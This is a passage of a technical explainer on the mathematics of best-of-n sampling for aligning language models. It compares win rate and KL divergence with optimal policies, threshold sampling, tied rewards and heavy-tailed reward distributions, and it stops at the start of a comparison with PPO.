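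Its density takes two steps to derive. The compulsory draw falls below u with probability u, and all the additional draws do so with probability exp(−μ(1 − u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives

(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

The win rate of Best-of-Poisson is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − exp(−μ))/μ². Khalaf and colleagues also derive its KL divergence and compare it with that of the optimal tilt at the same average reward, which with uniform rewards means the same win rate. They report a gap of at most 0.007 nats. This bound is correct but loose, since their formulas give a maximum gap of about 0.0007 nats, near μ = 3, equivalent to less than 0.02 percentage points of win rate. At small n, ordinary best-of-n is much further from the frontier, with a gap of about 0.02 nats. Best-of-Poisson also lets a developer vary μ continuously.

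Other samplers approach the tilt by adding randomness to the choice among a fixed number of draws. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature. Its distribution converges to the exponential tilt as n grows, with an error bound proportional to 1/n. The ExpBoN method of Liu and colleagues divides each reward by the temperature, adds random noise from an exponential distribution, and returns the answer with the highest total. They show that the output is a mixture of the exact tilt and another distribution whose weight shrinks exponentially with n.

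In one of their examples, with three possible answers and n = 10, the KL divergence between the tilt and the sampler's output is 0.0004 nats for ExpBoN and 0.006 for soft best-of-n. If we apply their formula to the tilt with a win rate of 80 percent, the exact part has a weight of 90 percent after 10 draws and 99 percent after 20. Unlike the Poisson identity, these methods can target the tilt of any reward. But they use the numerical size of the reward, so targeting the win-rate frontier would require first converting rewards to quantiles.

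### Threshold sampling falls short

Not every sensible way of picking good samples comes close to the frontier. Threshold sampling, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws answers from the base model until one reaches a fixed reward, and returns that answer. They found that it has a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than best-of-n.

Let w be the probability that a single draw passes. The returned answer is a random one from the top fraction w of the base model's answers, so its average quantile, which is the win rate, is 1 − w/2. Each possible returned answer is 1/w times as likely as under the base model, so the KL divergence is log(1/w). OpenAI had already noted in its article on Goodhart's law that taking the first sample that falls in any subset gives a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's probability.

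Suppose a developer wants a win rate of 90 percent. The threshold must then admit the top fifth of answers.

| Method with a 90% win rate | Average number of draws | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold sampling, w = 0.2 | 5 | 1.609 |
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 1.308 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 8.87 | 9.87 | 1.303 |
| Optimal policy, c = 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.303 |

At a 90 percent win rate, threshold sampling has 0.31 nats more KL divergence than the optimal policy, while best-of-9 has 0.006 more. Raising the threshold doesn't close this gap. At high win rates, the optimal policy's divergence is about log(2/w) − 1, so threshold sampling's excess approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307 nats, while best-of-n's excess approaches zero. At equal KL divergence in this range, threshold sampling loses about e/2 times as many comparisons as the optimal policy, or about 36 percent more. With w = 0.2, for example,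 threshold sampling has a divergence of 1.609 nats and loses 10 percent of comparisons, while the optimal policy at the same divergence loses 7.4 percent.

Threshold sampling's weakness is that it treats all passing answers the same. It is as likely to return an answer that barely passes as the best answer the model can write. Best-of-n and the optimal policy, by contrast, favor better answers at every level of quality.

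Threshold sampling does need fewer draws than best-of-n. In the table, it reached a 90 percent win rate with 5 draws on average instead of 9, and at high win rates it needs about half as many. Beirami and colleagues therefore describe it as the more effective way to raise reward on a fixed computing budget.

No rule that returns one of its own draws can have a higher win rate than threshold sampling for the same average number of draws. If a rule makes m draws on average, and some set of answers has probability p under the base model, then on average mp of the draws land in that set. The returned answer therefore comes from the set with probability at most mp, so no density ratio can exceed m. Under this cap, the highest average quantile comes from giving the top 1/m of answers a ratio of m and all other answers zero, which is what threshold sampling does. Threshold sampling is therefore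 optimal for a given average number of draws, but clearly suboptimal for a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues leave open how best to balance draws, reward and KL divergence together, and suggest that combining the two methods might help.

The number of draws needed for any one answer is unpredictable, however. With w = 0.2, about one answer in 87 takes more than 20 draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that this number yields an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. If the answer came on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero when M = 1. Sriraman and Block (2026) also use an idealized threshold policy, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, to analyze a variant of best-of-n that resists reward errors.

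So far w has been the same for every prompt, which is hard to arrange. If a developer sets one reward threshold for all prompts, answers will pass it easily on some prompts and rarely on others. Suppose half of the base model's answers pass on one prompt and one twentieth pass on another. The win rates are 75 and 97.5 percent, averaging 86.3 percent, and the KL divergences average 1.84 nats. With separate thresholds that gave both prompts a divergence of 1.84 nats, the average win rate would be 92.1 percent. The optimal policy would reach 94.2 percent at the same divergence. Best-of-n avoids the loss caused by using a single threshold, because the same n gives every prompt the same KL divergence without any adjustment.

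## Does the result hold for real models, with repeated answers and tied rewards?

A language model can give the same answer twice, and two different answers can get the same reward. In either case, the formulas for best-of-n's KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, and win rate, n/(n + 1), become upper bounds instead of the exact values they are for continuous rewards. Beirami and colleagues proved this for repeated answers. The formulas' errors are negligible when every answer is unlikely and large when one answer has most of the probability. The frontier from the continuous case is still a valid limit on every prompt, and best-of-n's win rate is usually within a percentage point of the best possible for the same KL divergence.

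### Why the formulas become upper bounds

We can arrange a prompt's answers from worst to best along the line from 0 to 1, giving each a band as wide as its probability. For the capital of Australia, "Sydney." takes the band from 0 to 0.5, "Canberra." the band from 0.5 to 0.8, and the long answer the band from 0.8 to 1. Best-of-n is then equivalent to drawing n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning the answer whose band contains the highest. It therefore returns an answer with a band from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ.

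With continuous rewards, best-of-2's density ratio would rise from 0 to 1 across the "Sydney." band. But "Sydney." is a single answer, so it has a single density ratio, the band's average of 0.5. Averaging the ratios before taking logarithms lowers the KL divergence, so best-of-2's KL divergence on this prompt is 0.141 nats instead of the formula's 0.193.

The win rate falls for a different reason, which is that three or more answers sometimes tie for best. Suppose we draw n + 1 answers, pick one at random as the opponent, and let best-of-n choose from the rest. If two answers tie for best, the opponent is twice as likely to be at the top as it would be without the tie, but it then gets only half a win, so the win rate stays the same. If three or more tie, the opponent is at least three times as likely to be at the top and still gets half a win, so best-of-n's win rate falls. This depends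 on counting a tie as half a win. Gui and colleagues' formal definition counts it as a full win, which would give the base model a win rate above 50 percent against itself.

Beirami and colleagues assume that every answer has a different reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, calls this assumption strong and rarely met, and extends the KL bound to tied rewards. The extension relies on a condition that holds if best-of-n breaks ties at random, because tied answers then keep their relative proportions from the base model.

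The frontier needs no correction, because no policy on a prompt with discrete answers can exceed the continuous frontier. Spreading each answer's probability evenly over its band turns any such policy into a continuous one with the same KL divergence and win rate. The win rate is the same because an answer that ties with its own copies has a chance of winning equal to the midpoint of its band. Different answers with tied rewards can share one band, which never raises the KL divergence.

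### How large the errors can be

Let δ be the probability of the most likely answer to a prompt. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, and that the win rate formula, n/(n + 1), is too high by at most (n − 1)δ/2. The KL error is negligible when n²δ is far below 1, and the win rate error is negligible when nδ is far below 1. An appendix to Gui and colleagues' paper gives a bound on the KL error that is half as large.

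Long answers easily meet these conditions. If every token had a probability of at most 0.8, a 100-token answer would have a probability of at most 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. The KL formula would then be off by at most about 0.0004 nats, even at n = 1,000.

The bounds are also very loose. With 1,000 equally likely answers and n = 16, they allow errors of 0.48 nats and 0.75 percentage points, while the actual errors are about 0.00001 nats and 0.0001 percentage points. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found a similarly fast decline in a related quantity, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal tilt. For d equally likely answers and the logarithmic reward that makes best-of-n exactly optimal in the continuous case, this divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), so ten times as many answers make it a hundred times smaller.

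The win-rate bound is enough to show that best-of-n is nearly optimal on such prompts. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most the formula's value, so no policy with the same divergence can exceed the continuous frontier's win rate at that value. Best-of-n wins at least n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)δ/2 of the time, so it falls short of the best possible win rate by at most the continuous shortfall plus (n − 1)δ/2. For n = 8 and δ = 0.001, that is 0.08 + 0.35 = 0.43 percentage points. The same limit applies to an average over many prompts, because the frontier is concave. If different answers tie, δ has to be the largest probability of any single reward value.

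### When one answer dominates

Beirami and colleagues' simplest example is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The better answer has a 75 percent chance of winning, since it beats the worse one and ties with itself.

| n | Actual KL (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n | Actual win rate | n/(n + 1) |
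|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 | 75.0% | 98.5% |

Once best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, further draws change almost nothing. The KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the win rate cannot exceed 75 percent, but the formula for KL divergence grows without limit as n increases. In general, if the best answer has probability ε under the base model, the KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε) nats and the win rate cannot exceed 1 − ε/2.

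The divergence can also level off and then rise again. In another of their examples, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence stays near log 4, or 1.39 nats, until n is in the thousands and best-of-n starts to select the rare answer. It then climbs towards log 10,000, or 9.21 nats.

To get better estimates on such prompts, Beirami and colleagues use the probability ε that the base model gives to the answer best-of-n returned. Their estimate of the KL divergence is

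(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

The estimate treats the returned answer as the best one available and the answers below it as continuously distributed. For the coin at n = 8, it gives 0.672 nats, close to the true 0.668. It never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

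### Two reward levels

In the coin example, best-of-n is exactly on the frontier for that prompt. This also holds whenever the reward has only two levels, such as pass or fail on a mathematics problem, no matter how many different answers share each level.

Suppose the base model succeeds with probability p and a policy succeeds with probability q. A success has a 1 − p/2 chance of winning, and a failure has a (1 − p)/2 chance. The difference is always one half, so the policy's win rate is

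1/2 + (q − p)/2.

Sriraman and Block note that expected reward and win rate measure the same thing when rewards are binary. To reach a success rate of q, a policy must move probability from failures to successes, and by the chain rule it has the least KL divergence if it changes nothing else. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking changes nothing else, because it preserves the relative probabilities of any two successful answers and of any two failures. So no other policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher win rate.

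Random tie-breaking matters here because a preference among tied answers can increase the KL divergence without increasing the win rate. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, and half of the correct ones use British spelling. If best-of-n always prefers British spelling when correct answers tie, its KL divergence approaches log 4 as n grows, double the log 2 it would approach with random tie-breaking. The win rate approaches 75 percent in both cases.

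### Three answers, and a conjecture that fails

With three reward levels, best-of-n is no longer exactly optimal. Beirami and colleagues consider a prompt whose answers, from worst to best, have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. By their definition, the answers' win rates are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95 (the paper misprints the first two as 0.3 and 0.75). Recomputing the curves with the correct values gives the following.

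| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest win rate on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.145 | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 0.445 | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 0.847 | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Best-of-n is still within a percentage point of the optimum, although the gap at n = 4 is larger than it would be with continuous rewards. Threshold sampling again does worse than best-of-n. If it rejects only the worst answer, it wins 65 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 0.357 nats, while best-of-3 wins 68.3 percent of the time at 0.315 nats.

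Beirami and colleagues also conjectured that, on any prompt, the win rate of best-of-n is no higher than the win rate on the best-of-n curve for continuous rewards at the same KL divergence.

A prompt with seven possible answers disproves the conjecture. Let the worst answer have probability 1/3 and the six better ones 1/9 each. Best-of-2 returns the worst answer with probability 1/9 and the others, from second-worst to best, with probabilities 7/81, 9/81, 11/81, 13/81, 15/81 and 17/81. Its KL divergence is 0.1706 nats, and its win rate is 65.91 percent, which is above the conjectured maximum of 65.63 percent for that divergence.

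The violation is small. With continuous rewards, best-of-2 avoids the very worst answers more than it should, which increases its KL divergence. Here the bottom third of the range is a single answer, so best-of-2 cannot rank anything within it. This reduces the KL divergence by more than enough to make up for the lost wins. The win rate is still below the continuous frontier, which is 66.6 percent at this divergence.

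### Prompts of unequal difficulty

With continuous rewards, a fixed n gives every prompt the same KL divergence, which is also the best way to distribute a given average KL divergence across prompts. This no longer holds when some prompts are easy and others hard, so best-of-n can be exactly optimal on each prompt separately and still fall short of the best possible average win rate.

When each prompt has two reward levels, success and failure, the policy with the highest average win rate uses the same tilt constant c on every prompt, as it does with continuous rewards. A success and a failure differ by one half in their chance of winning, so the tilt multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by exp(c/2). This adds c/2 to the log odds, whatever the prompt's difficulty. Best-of-n with a fixed n adds more on easy prompts than on hard ones.

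For example, suppose the base model succeeds 50 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 1 percent of the time on the other half. The optimal policy in the table has the same average KL divergence as best-of-8.

| Policy | Base success rate | New success rate | Increase in log-odds | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 50% | 99.6% | 5.54 | 0.668 | 74.8% |
| Best-of-8 | 1% | 7.7% | 2.11 | 0.093 | 53.4% |
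| Optimal | 50% | 94.6% | 2.86 | 0.483 | 72.3% |
| Optimal | 1% | 15.0% | 2.86 | 0.277 | 57.0% |

At a KL divergence of 0.380 nats, best-of-8 has an average win rate of 64.1 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for the optimum. This shortfall of about 0.6 percentage points is seven times that of best-of-8 with continuous rewards. Best-of-8 diverges too much on the easy prompts, where further divergence would raise the win rate by only 9 percentage points per nat, compared with 24 on the hard ones. At n = 64 the shortfall is only 0.06 points, because the divergence on the easy prompts cannot exceed log 2.

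Choosing n by difficulty removes almost all of the loss. Using best-of-4 on the easy prompts and best-of-16 on the hard ones gives an average win rate of 64.4 percent at 0.366 nats, within 0.01 percentage points of the optimum at that divergence. However, this takes an average of 10 draws per prompt instead of 8, and the developer has to know which prompts are hard.

Researchers already vary n between prompts to save computation. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) first draws a few answers to each prompt to estimate how the rewards are spread, then divides the remaining draws among the prompts accordingly. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, it did better than a fixed n with the same total number of draws and remained competitive with a fixed n that used 20 percent more draws.

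*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) instead predicts difficulty before sampling. If a single draw succeeds with probability γ, then one more draw after k attempts raises the chance of at least one success by (1 − γ)ᵏγ. In the example, a ninth draw raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points on an easy prompt and 0.9 on a hard one. The method also gives fewer draws to prompts that look unsolvable. Both approaches are designed to use draws efficiently rather than KL divergence, but in this example either goal favors more draws on the hard prompts.

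### Short factual answers and long open-ended ones

Beirami and colleagues tested the KL formula on Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. They used four prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Two called for short answers: "What is the capital of France?" and a request to turn a sentence about tomorrow's rain into a yes/no question. The other two asked for a description of a computer motherboard's function and three tips for staying healthy.

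For two prompts whose answers varied little, including the one about France, the formula gave values that were far too high, even when n was about 20. Their new estimate was much lower and lay close to a tighter upper bound they had proved. The reason is the same as in the coin example. If a model gives one correct answer 95 percent of the time, best-of-n can move it by at most 0.05 nats and raise its win rate to at most 52.5 percent. The formulas for n = 20 would give 2.05 nats and 95.2 percent.

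The experiment illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is, because Beirami and colleagues chose the four prompts by hand. They also used the base model's log-probability as the reward, so the most likely answer always had the highest reward. This makes the formula's error especially large. When they rewarded short answers instead, they saw similar trends.

Long answers rarely repeat, but their rewards can still tie. A grader that only marks proofs right or wrong gives just two reward levels, even if the model never writes the same proof twice. If one proof in five is correct, best-of-n's KL divergence can never exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, although the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. A reward model that gives almost every essay a different score does not cause this error.

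## Is best-of-n also near-optimal for expected reward?

Best-of-n comes close to the highest possible average reward only for some reward distributions, although its win rate is close to the highest possible for any reward function without ties. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve, best-of-n achieves 91 to 93 percent of the largest possible gain in average reward for n between 2 and 64. For other distributions, the share ranges from 100 percent to practically zero.

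### Ranks and reward sizes

Let Q(u) be the reward of an answer with reward quantile u. Best-of-n returns answers with density n · u^(n−1) over the quantiles, whatever the reward scale. Its average reward is therefore

∫ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du, integrating from 0 to 1,

a formula that *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives for any distribution of rewards. Stretching the reward scale without changing the order of the answers changes Q but not the density.

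The policy with the highest average reward at a given KL divergence does change with the reward scale, since it reweights the base model by exp(c · Q(u)). Each shape of Q therefore has its own frontier for average reward, whereas win rate has a single frontier. Best-of-n can be on the frontier for one reward scale and far below it for another, even when both scales rank all the answers identically.

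As with win rate, a policy's shortfall in average reward equals its KL divergence from the optimal tilt, divided by c. Best-of-n tilts by log u, while the optimal policy tilts by Q(u). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n exactly solves the KL-regularized objective when the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1).

The answer then depends on how closely the actual reward resembles log u, which rises by 3.9 between the 1st percentile and the median but by only 0.7 between the median and the very best answer. A reward has a similar shape if bad answers differ greatly and good ones are all about equally good, and the opposite shape if most answers are mediocre and a few are superb. Uniformly distributed rewards lie in between. For these and for pass-or-fail rewards, the average reward is the win rate on another scale, so the earlier results apply unchanged.

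### Rewards that follow a bell curve

Suppose the base model's rewards are normally distributed, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean. Multiplying the normal density exp(−z²/2) by exp(tz) gives another normal density with the same spread, centered on t instead of 0. The logarithm of the density ratio is tz − t²/2, which averages t²/2 under the new density. A KL divergence of D therefore allows a gain of

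t = √(2D) standard deviations.

Best-of-n's gain is the average of the largest of n standard normal numbers.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Largest possible gain | Share achieved | Extra KL at equal gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 92% | 0.19 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% | 0.66 |

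The shortfall in expected reward is moderate, but it hardly shrinks as n grows. Best-of-64 has 0.43 nats more KL divergence than necessary for its expected reward, compared with only 0.0001 nats more than necessary for its win rate. The excess for expected reward keeps growing with n, roughly as half of log log n.

Best-of-8 falls short because it can make an answer at most eight times as likely as it was under the original model. The optimal policy at the same KL divergence makes an answer three standard deviations above the mean 32 times as likely. It returns answers at least that good 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for best-of-8. But it also returns a below-average answer 6 percent of the time, compared with about 0.4 percent for best-of-8.

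Maximizing average reward therefore conflicts with maximizing win rate. At a KL divergence of 1.204 nats, the policy with the highest average reward wins 86.4 percent of comparisons with the base model, while best-of-8 wins 88.9 percent. The policy with the highest win rate, 89.0 percent, raises average reward by 1.45 standard deviations, only slightly more than best-of-8's 1.42. So most of best-of-8's shortfall in reward comes from using the ranks of rewards rather than their sizes.

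Best-of-n loses more when rewards are more widely spread on some prompts than on others. Equal KL divergence on every prompt is best for win rate, but average reward is higher if the policy diverges more on the prompts with widely spread rewards. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. Best-of-8 gains 1.42 × 2 = 2.85 on average. The optimal policy with the same average KL divergence gains 3.47, with a divergence of 0.24 nats on the prompts with standard deviation 1 and 2.17 nats on the others. Best-of-8 therefore achieves 82 percent of the possible gain, compared with 92 percent when rewards are equally spread on all prompts.

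*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normal, with some skew to the left, which favors best-of-n. But each text began with five random tokens instead of a real prompt, and we can't tell from the pooled scores how rewards are spread within a single prompt.

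### A ceiling for every method

Rewards need not be exactly normal for the square root to limit them. Mroueh proves that if the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², no policy can raise the average reward by more than

√(2σ² · KL).

A reward r is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if the average of exp(t(r − μ)) under the base model is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t, where μ is the mean reward. Roughly, this means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Any reward between −M and M is sub-Gaussian with σ = M.

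*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof. For any function f, its average under a policy is at most the policy's KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base model. Setting f = t(r − μ) and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2,

and the right side is smallest at t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals the square-root limit. Uniform rewards between 0 and 1 have σ² = 1/12, so the earlier bound on win rate, 1/2 + √(D/6), is a special case.

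For best-of-n, we can replace the KL divergence in the bound with log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh also cites a lower bound: if the reward's upper tail is at least as heavy as a normal distribution's, best-of-n's gain grows at least in proportion to √(log n) for large n. No algorithm can exceed the upper bound, which can be higher only for a base model whose rewards have heavier tails. If the rewards are sub-gamma, a class that includes exponential tails, the upper bound becomes √(2σ² · KL) + c · KL, where c is here a scale parameter of the tail.

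These are limits on what any policy can gain, so they don't show whether best-of-n gets close to them. Mroueh bounds best-of-n's distance from the optimal policy for rewards between −M and M. If n = exp(Δ), where Δ is the optimal policy's KL budget, the KL divergence between the two is at most exp(−Δ/2) times a factor that contains exp(2M/λ). But exp(2M/λ) grows with the budget, because λ, the optimal policy's penalty strength, shrinks. For uniform rewards between −1 and 1 and n = 8, the bound is over 10 billion nats. The actual divergence is 0.54 nats, and it approaches 0.72 nats rather than zero as n grows.

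### Long answers

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-n and the reward-optimal policy become equivalent, in a per-token sense, as answers get longer. They assume that the model draws each of an answer's m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The optimal policy is allowed a KL divergence from the model of δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and best-of-n uses n = exp(mδ) draws. As m grows, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero, and their average rewards per token become equal.

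The proof tracks how often each token appears in the answer that best-of-n returns. As answers get longer, these frequencies approach those of the optimal policy, so the reward per token approaches the optimal policy's too. The small remaining gap in reward then bounds best-of-n's divergence from the optimal policy.

Even under these assumptions, best-of-n's tokens are not independent. In an example with two tokens and n = 2, each token is the most valuable option for its position 33 percent of the time. If the tokens were independent, both would be the most valuable options 11 percent of the time, but this happens only 8 percent of the time.

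Yang and colleagues describe the total divergence as vanishingly small in their introduction, but their theorem covers only the divergence per token. If the rewards of individual tokens were normally distributed, the total reward would be too, and the results for normal distributions would apply. The divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy with the same drift would then be 0.20 nats at n = 8, 0.44 at n = 64 and 0.67 at n = 1,000. With n = exp(mδ), this total grows roughly as half the logarithm of m, although it still goes to zero when divided by m.

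The required number of draws is also impractically large. A drift of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens takes exp(10), or about 22,000 draws, and doubling the length squares that number. As answers get longer, the sum of many independent token rewards approaches a Gaussian. If n stayed fixed at 16, best-of-n would then achieve about 92 percent of the possible gain however long the answers were. The theorem therefore explains less about the success of best-of-n at n = 16 than the Gaussian calculation does.

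Independent tokens are a poor model of language. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text. This allows a penalty for repeated words but not a judgment of whether a proof is correct, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The conclusion is the same, with n = exp(mδ) and convergence per token.

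### When the two policies coincide exactly

For a single draw from a continuous distribution, the two policies are identical only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also write this condition as a distribution function. The reward must have a maximum b, and the share of base answers with rewards below r must be

exp((r − b)/s) for every r up to b,

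with some positive constant s. An answer's distance below the maximum then follows an exponential distribution with mean s, and best-of-n reduces the average distance to s/n. If the maximum is 10 and the base model averages 6, best-of-2 averages 8, best-of-4 averages 9 and best-of-8 averages 9.5. No policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average.

This condition may explain a surprising observation by Yang and colleagues. They generated random base distributions over more than 1,000 symbols and used the log-probabilities from a second random distribution as rewards. For every n up to 1,000, best-of-n's KL divergence from the optimal policy was at most 0.01 nats. With fewer than 10 symbols, it stayed below 0.5 nats. They may have generated the second distribution by drawing uniform numbers and rescaling them to add up to one, which is a simple way to do it. The rewards would then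 be logarithms of uniform numbers plus a constant, which is the case in which best-of-n is optimal. Other rewards might not give such close agreement.

### When a few answers carry most of the reward

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers in which best-of-n performs much worse. The answers have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 under the base model and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the base model's average reward is 0.086. Computing both curves gives the following.

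| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward of best-of-n | Highest possible average | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.174 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.318 | 66% |
| 8 | 1.023 | 0.370 | 0.486 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.639 | 0.530 | 0.618 | 83% |
| 50 | 2.618 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 99% |

Best-of-n falls short here because it returns the middle answer too often. That answer's reward is only slightly higher than the worst one's, but it outranks 75 percent of the base model's answers. Best-of-8 therefore returns it 56 percent of the time and the best answer only 34 percent. The optimal policy with the same KL divergence returns the best answer 56 percent of the time and the middle one 15 percent. It still returns the worst answer 30 percent of the time, because replacing it with the middle one would add little reward. Best-of-n roughly matches the optimal expected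 reward near n = 50, when its draws usually include the best answer.

An exponential upper tail has a similar effect with continuous rewards. Suppose the chance that a base answer's reward exceeds x is exp(−x), so the mean is 1. Best-of-8 raises the mean to 2.72, while the optimal policy with the same KL divergence raises it to 3.44, so best-of-8 achieves 70 percent of the possible gain. The sub-gamma ceiling on the mean is 3.76.

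With still heavier tails, the average reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy occasionally returns an answer with extremely high reward and otherwise behaves like the base model.

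For example, if the chance of a reward above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, the base model's mean reward is 2. A policy that copies the base model 99 percent of the time and otherwise returns one of the base model's top ten-billionth of answers by reward has an average reward of about 2,000, while best-of-2 averages 2.67. This policy's KL divergence is 0.174 nats, less than best-of-2's 0.193, but its win rate is only 50.5 percent.

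| Base model's rewards | Best-of-2 | Best-of-8 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential up to a maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform | 95% | 99.8% | practically 100% |
| Normal | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Exponential upper tail | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Heavy upper tail | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is best-of-n's gain in average reward as a share of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence. The zeros in the last row mean that best-of-n's gain is finite while the possible gain is unbounded. In practice, sampling from the policy that returns the top ten-billionth of answers would take billions of draws or a direct way of writing them.

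Kwa and colleagues also looked for such extreme answers by searching for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so unlikely under Llama that returning it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. So, at least for this reward model, they did not find the kind of tail that would make best-of-n look far from optimal.

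Soft best-of-n, which picks among its n draws at random but favors higher rewards, fixes the problem in the three-answer example because it uses the size of the rewards. A temperature λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the exponential tilt with β = λ from the output is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the output's KL divergence from the base model never exceeds the tilt's, even with unbounded rewards, so the temperature caps it at every n. Matching the tilt can take more draws than best-of-n uses, though. In the three-answer example, the tilt with the same KL divergence as best-of-8 makes the best answer 11 times as likely as it is under the base model, and no rule that picks from eight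 draws can make any answer more than eight times as likely. The sinh² bound guarantees that this tilt's divergence from the output is below 0.1 nats only when n is at least 155.

### When reward size matters more than rank

For a fixed number of draws, no selection rule achieves a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-n, because no rule can pick an answer better than the best one drawn. The size of the rewards affects which method is best only when we also want to keep KL divergence low.

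Expected reward is a meaningful target only if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. If a reward model learned from preferences that don't determine its scale, using ranks is an advantage. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n and suggests that a ranking-based objective may be less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the rewards, which often causes trouble in reinforcement learning.

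The size of each reward matters more when rewards are in real units, such as money or computing time saved, and the goal is a high total. Suppose a company asks a model for ways to speed up its software, and one suggestion in twenty saves a great deal while most save almost nothing. In the three-answer example, which is similar, best-of-8 wins 84.5 percent of comparisons with the base model, while the reward-optimal policy with the same drift wins only 77.9 percent. But the reward-optimal policy's average reward is 31 percent higher, so the company would prefer that policy for its larger savings.

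A developer can check which case applies without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and computed both best-of-n and the exponential tilt from the same pool. Plotting average reward against KL divergence for both methods on such a pool shows how much reward best-of-n loses by using only ranks. The pool has to be large enough to contain the rare answers that matter, because a sample of 100 would usually miss an answer that appears once in 1,000 draws.

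## How does best-of-n compare with PPO in experiments?

In published comparisons, PPO-based RLHF usually needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. However, PPO can move much further from the base model than best-of-n can with a practical n, and some PPO policies have scored higher. Part of the measured gap comes from how researchers estimate KL divergence. The rest has several possible causes, and few experiments have separated them.

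### Gao and colleagues' experiment

The most detailed comparison is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it, labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. The policies were models from the GPT-3 series, most with 1.2 billion parameters, and all were first trained on human-written answers to instructions.

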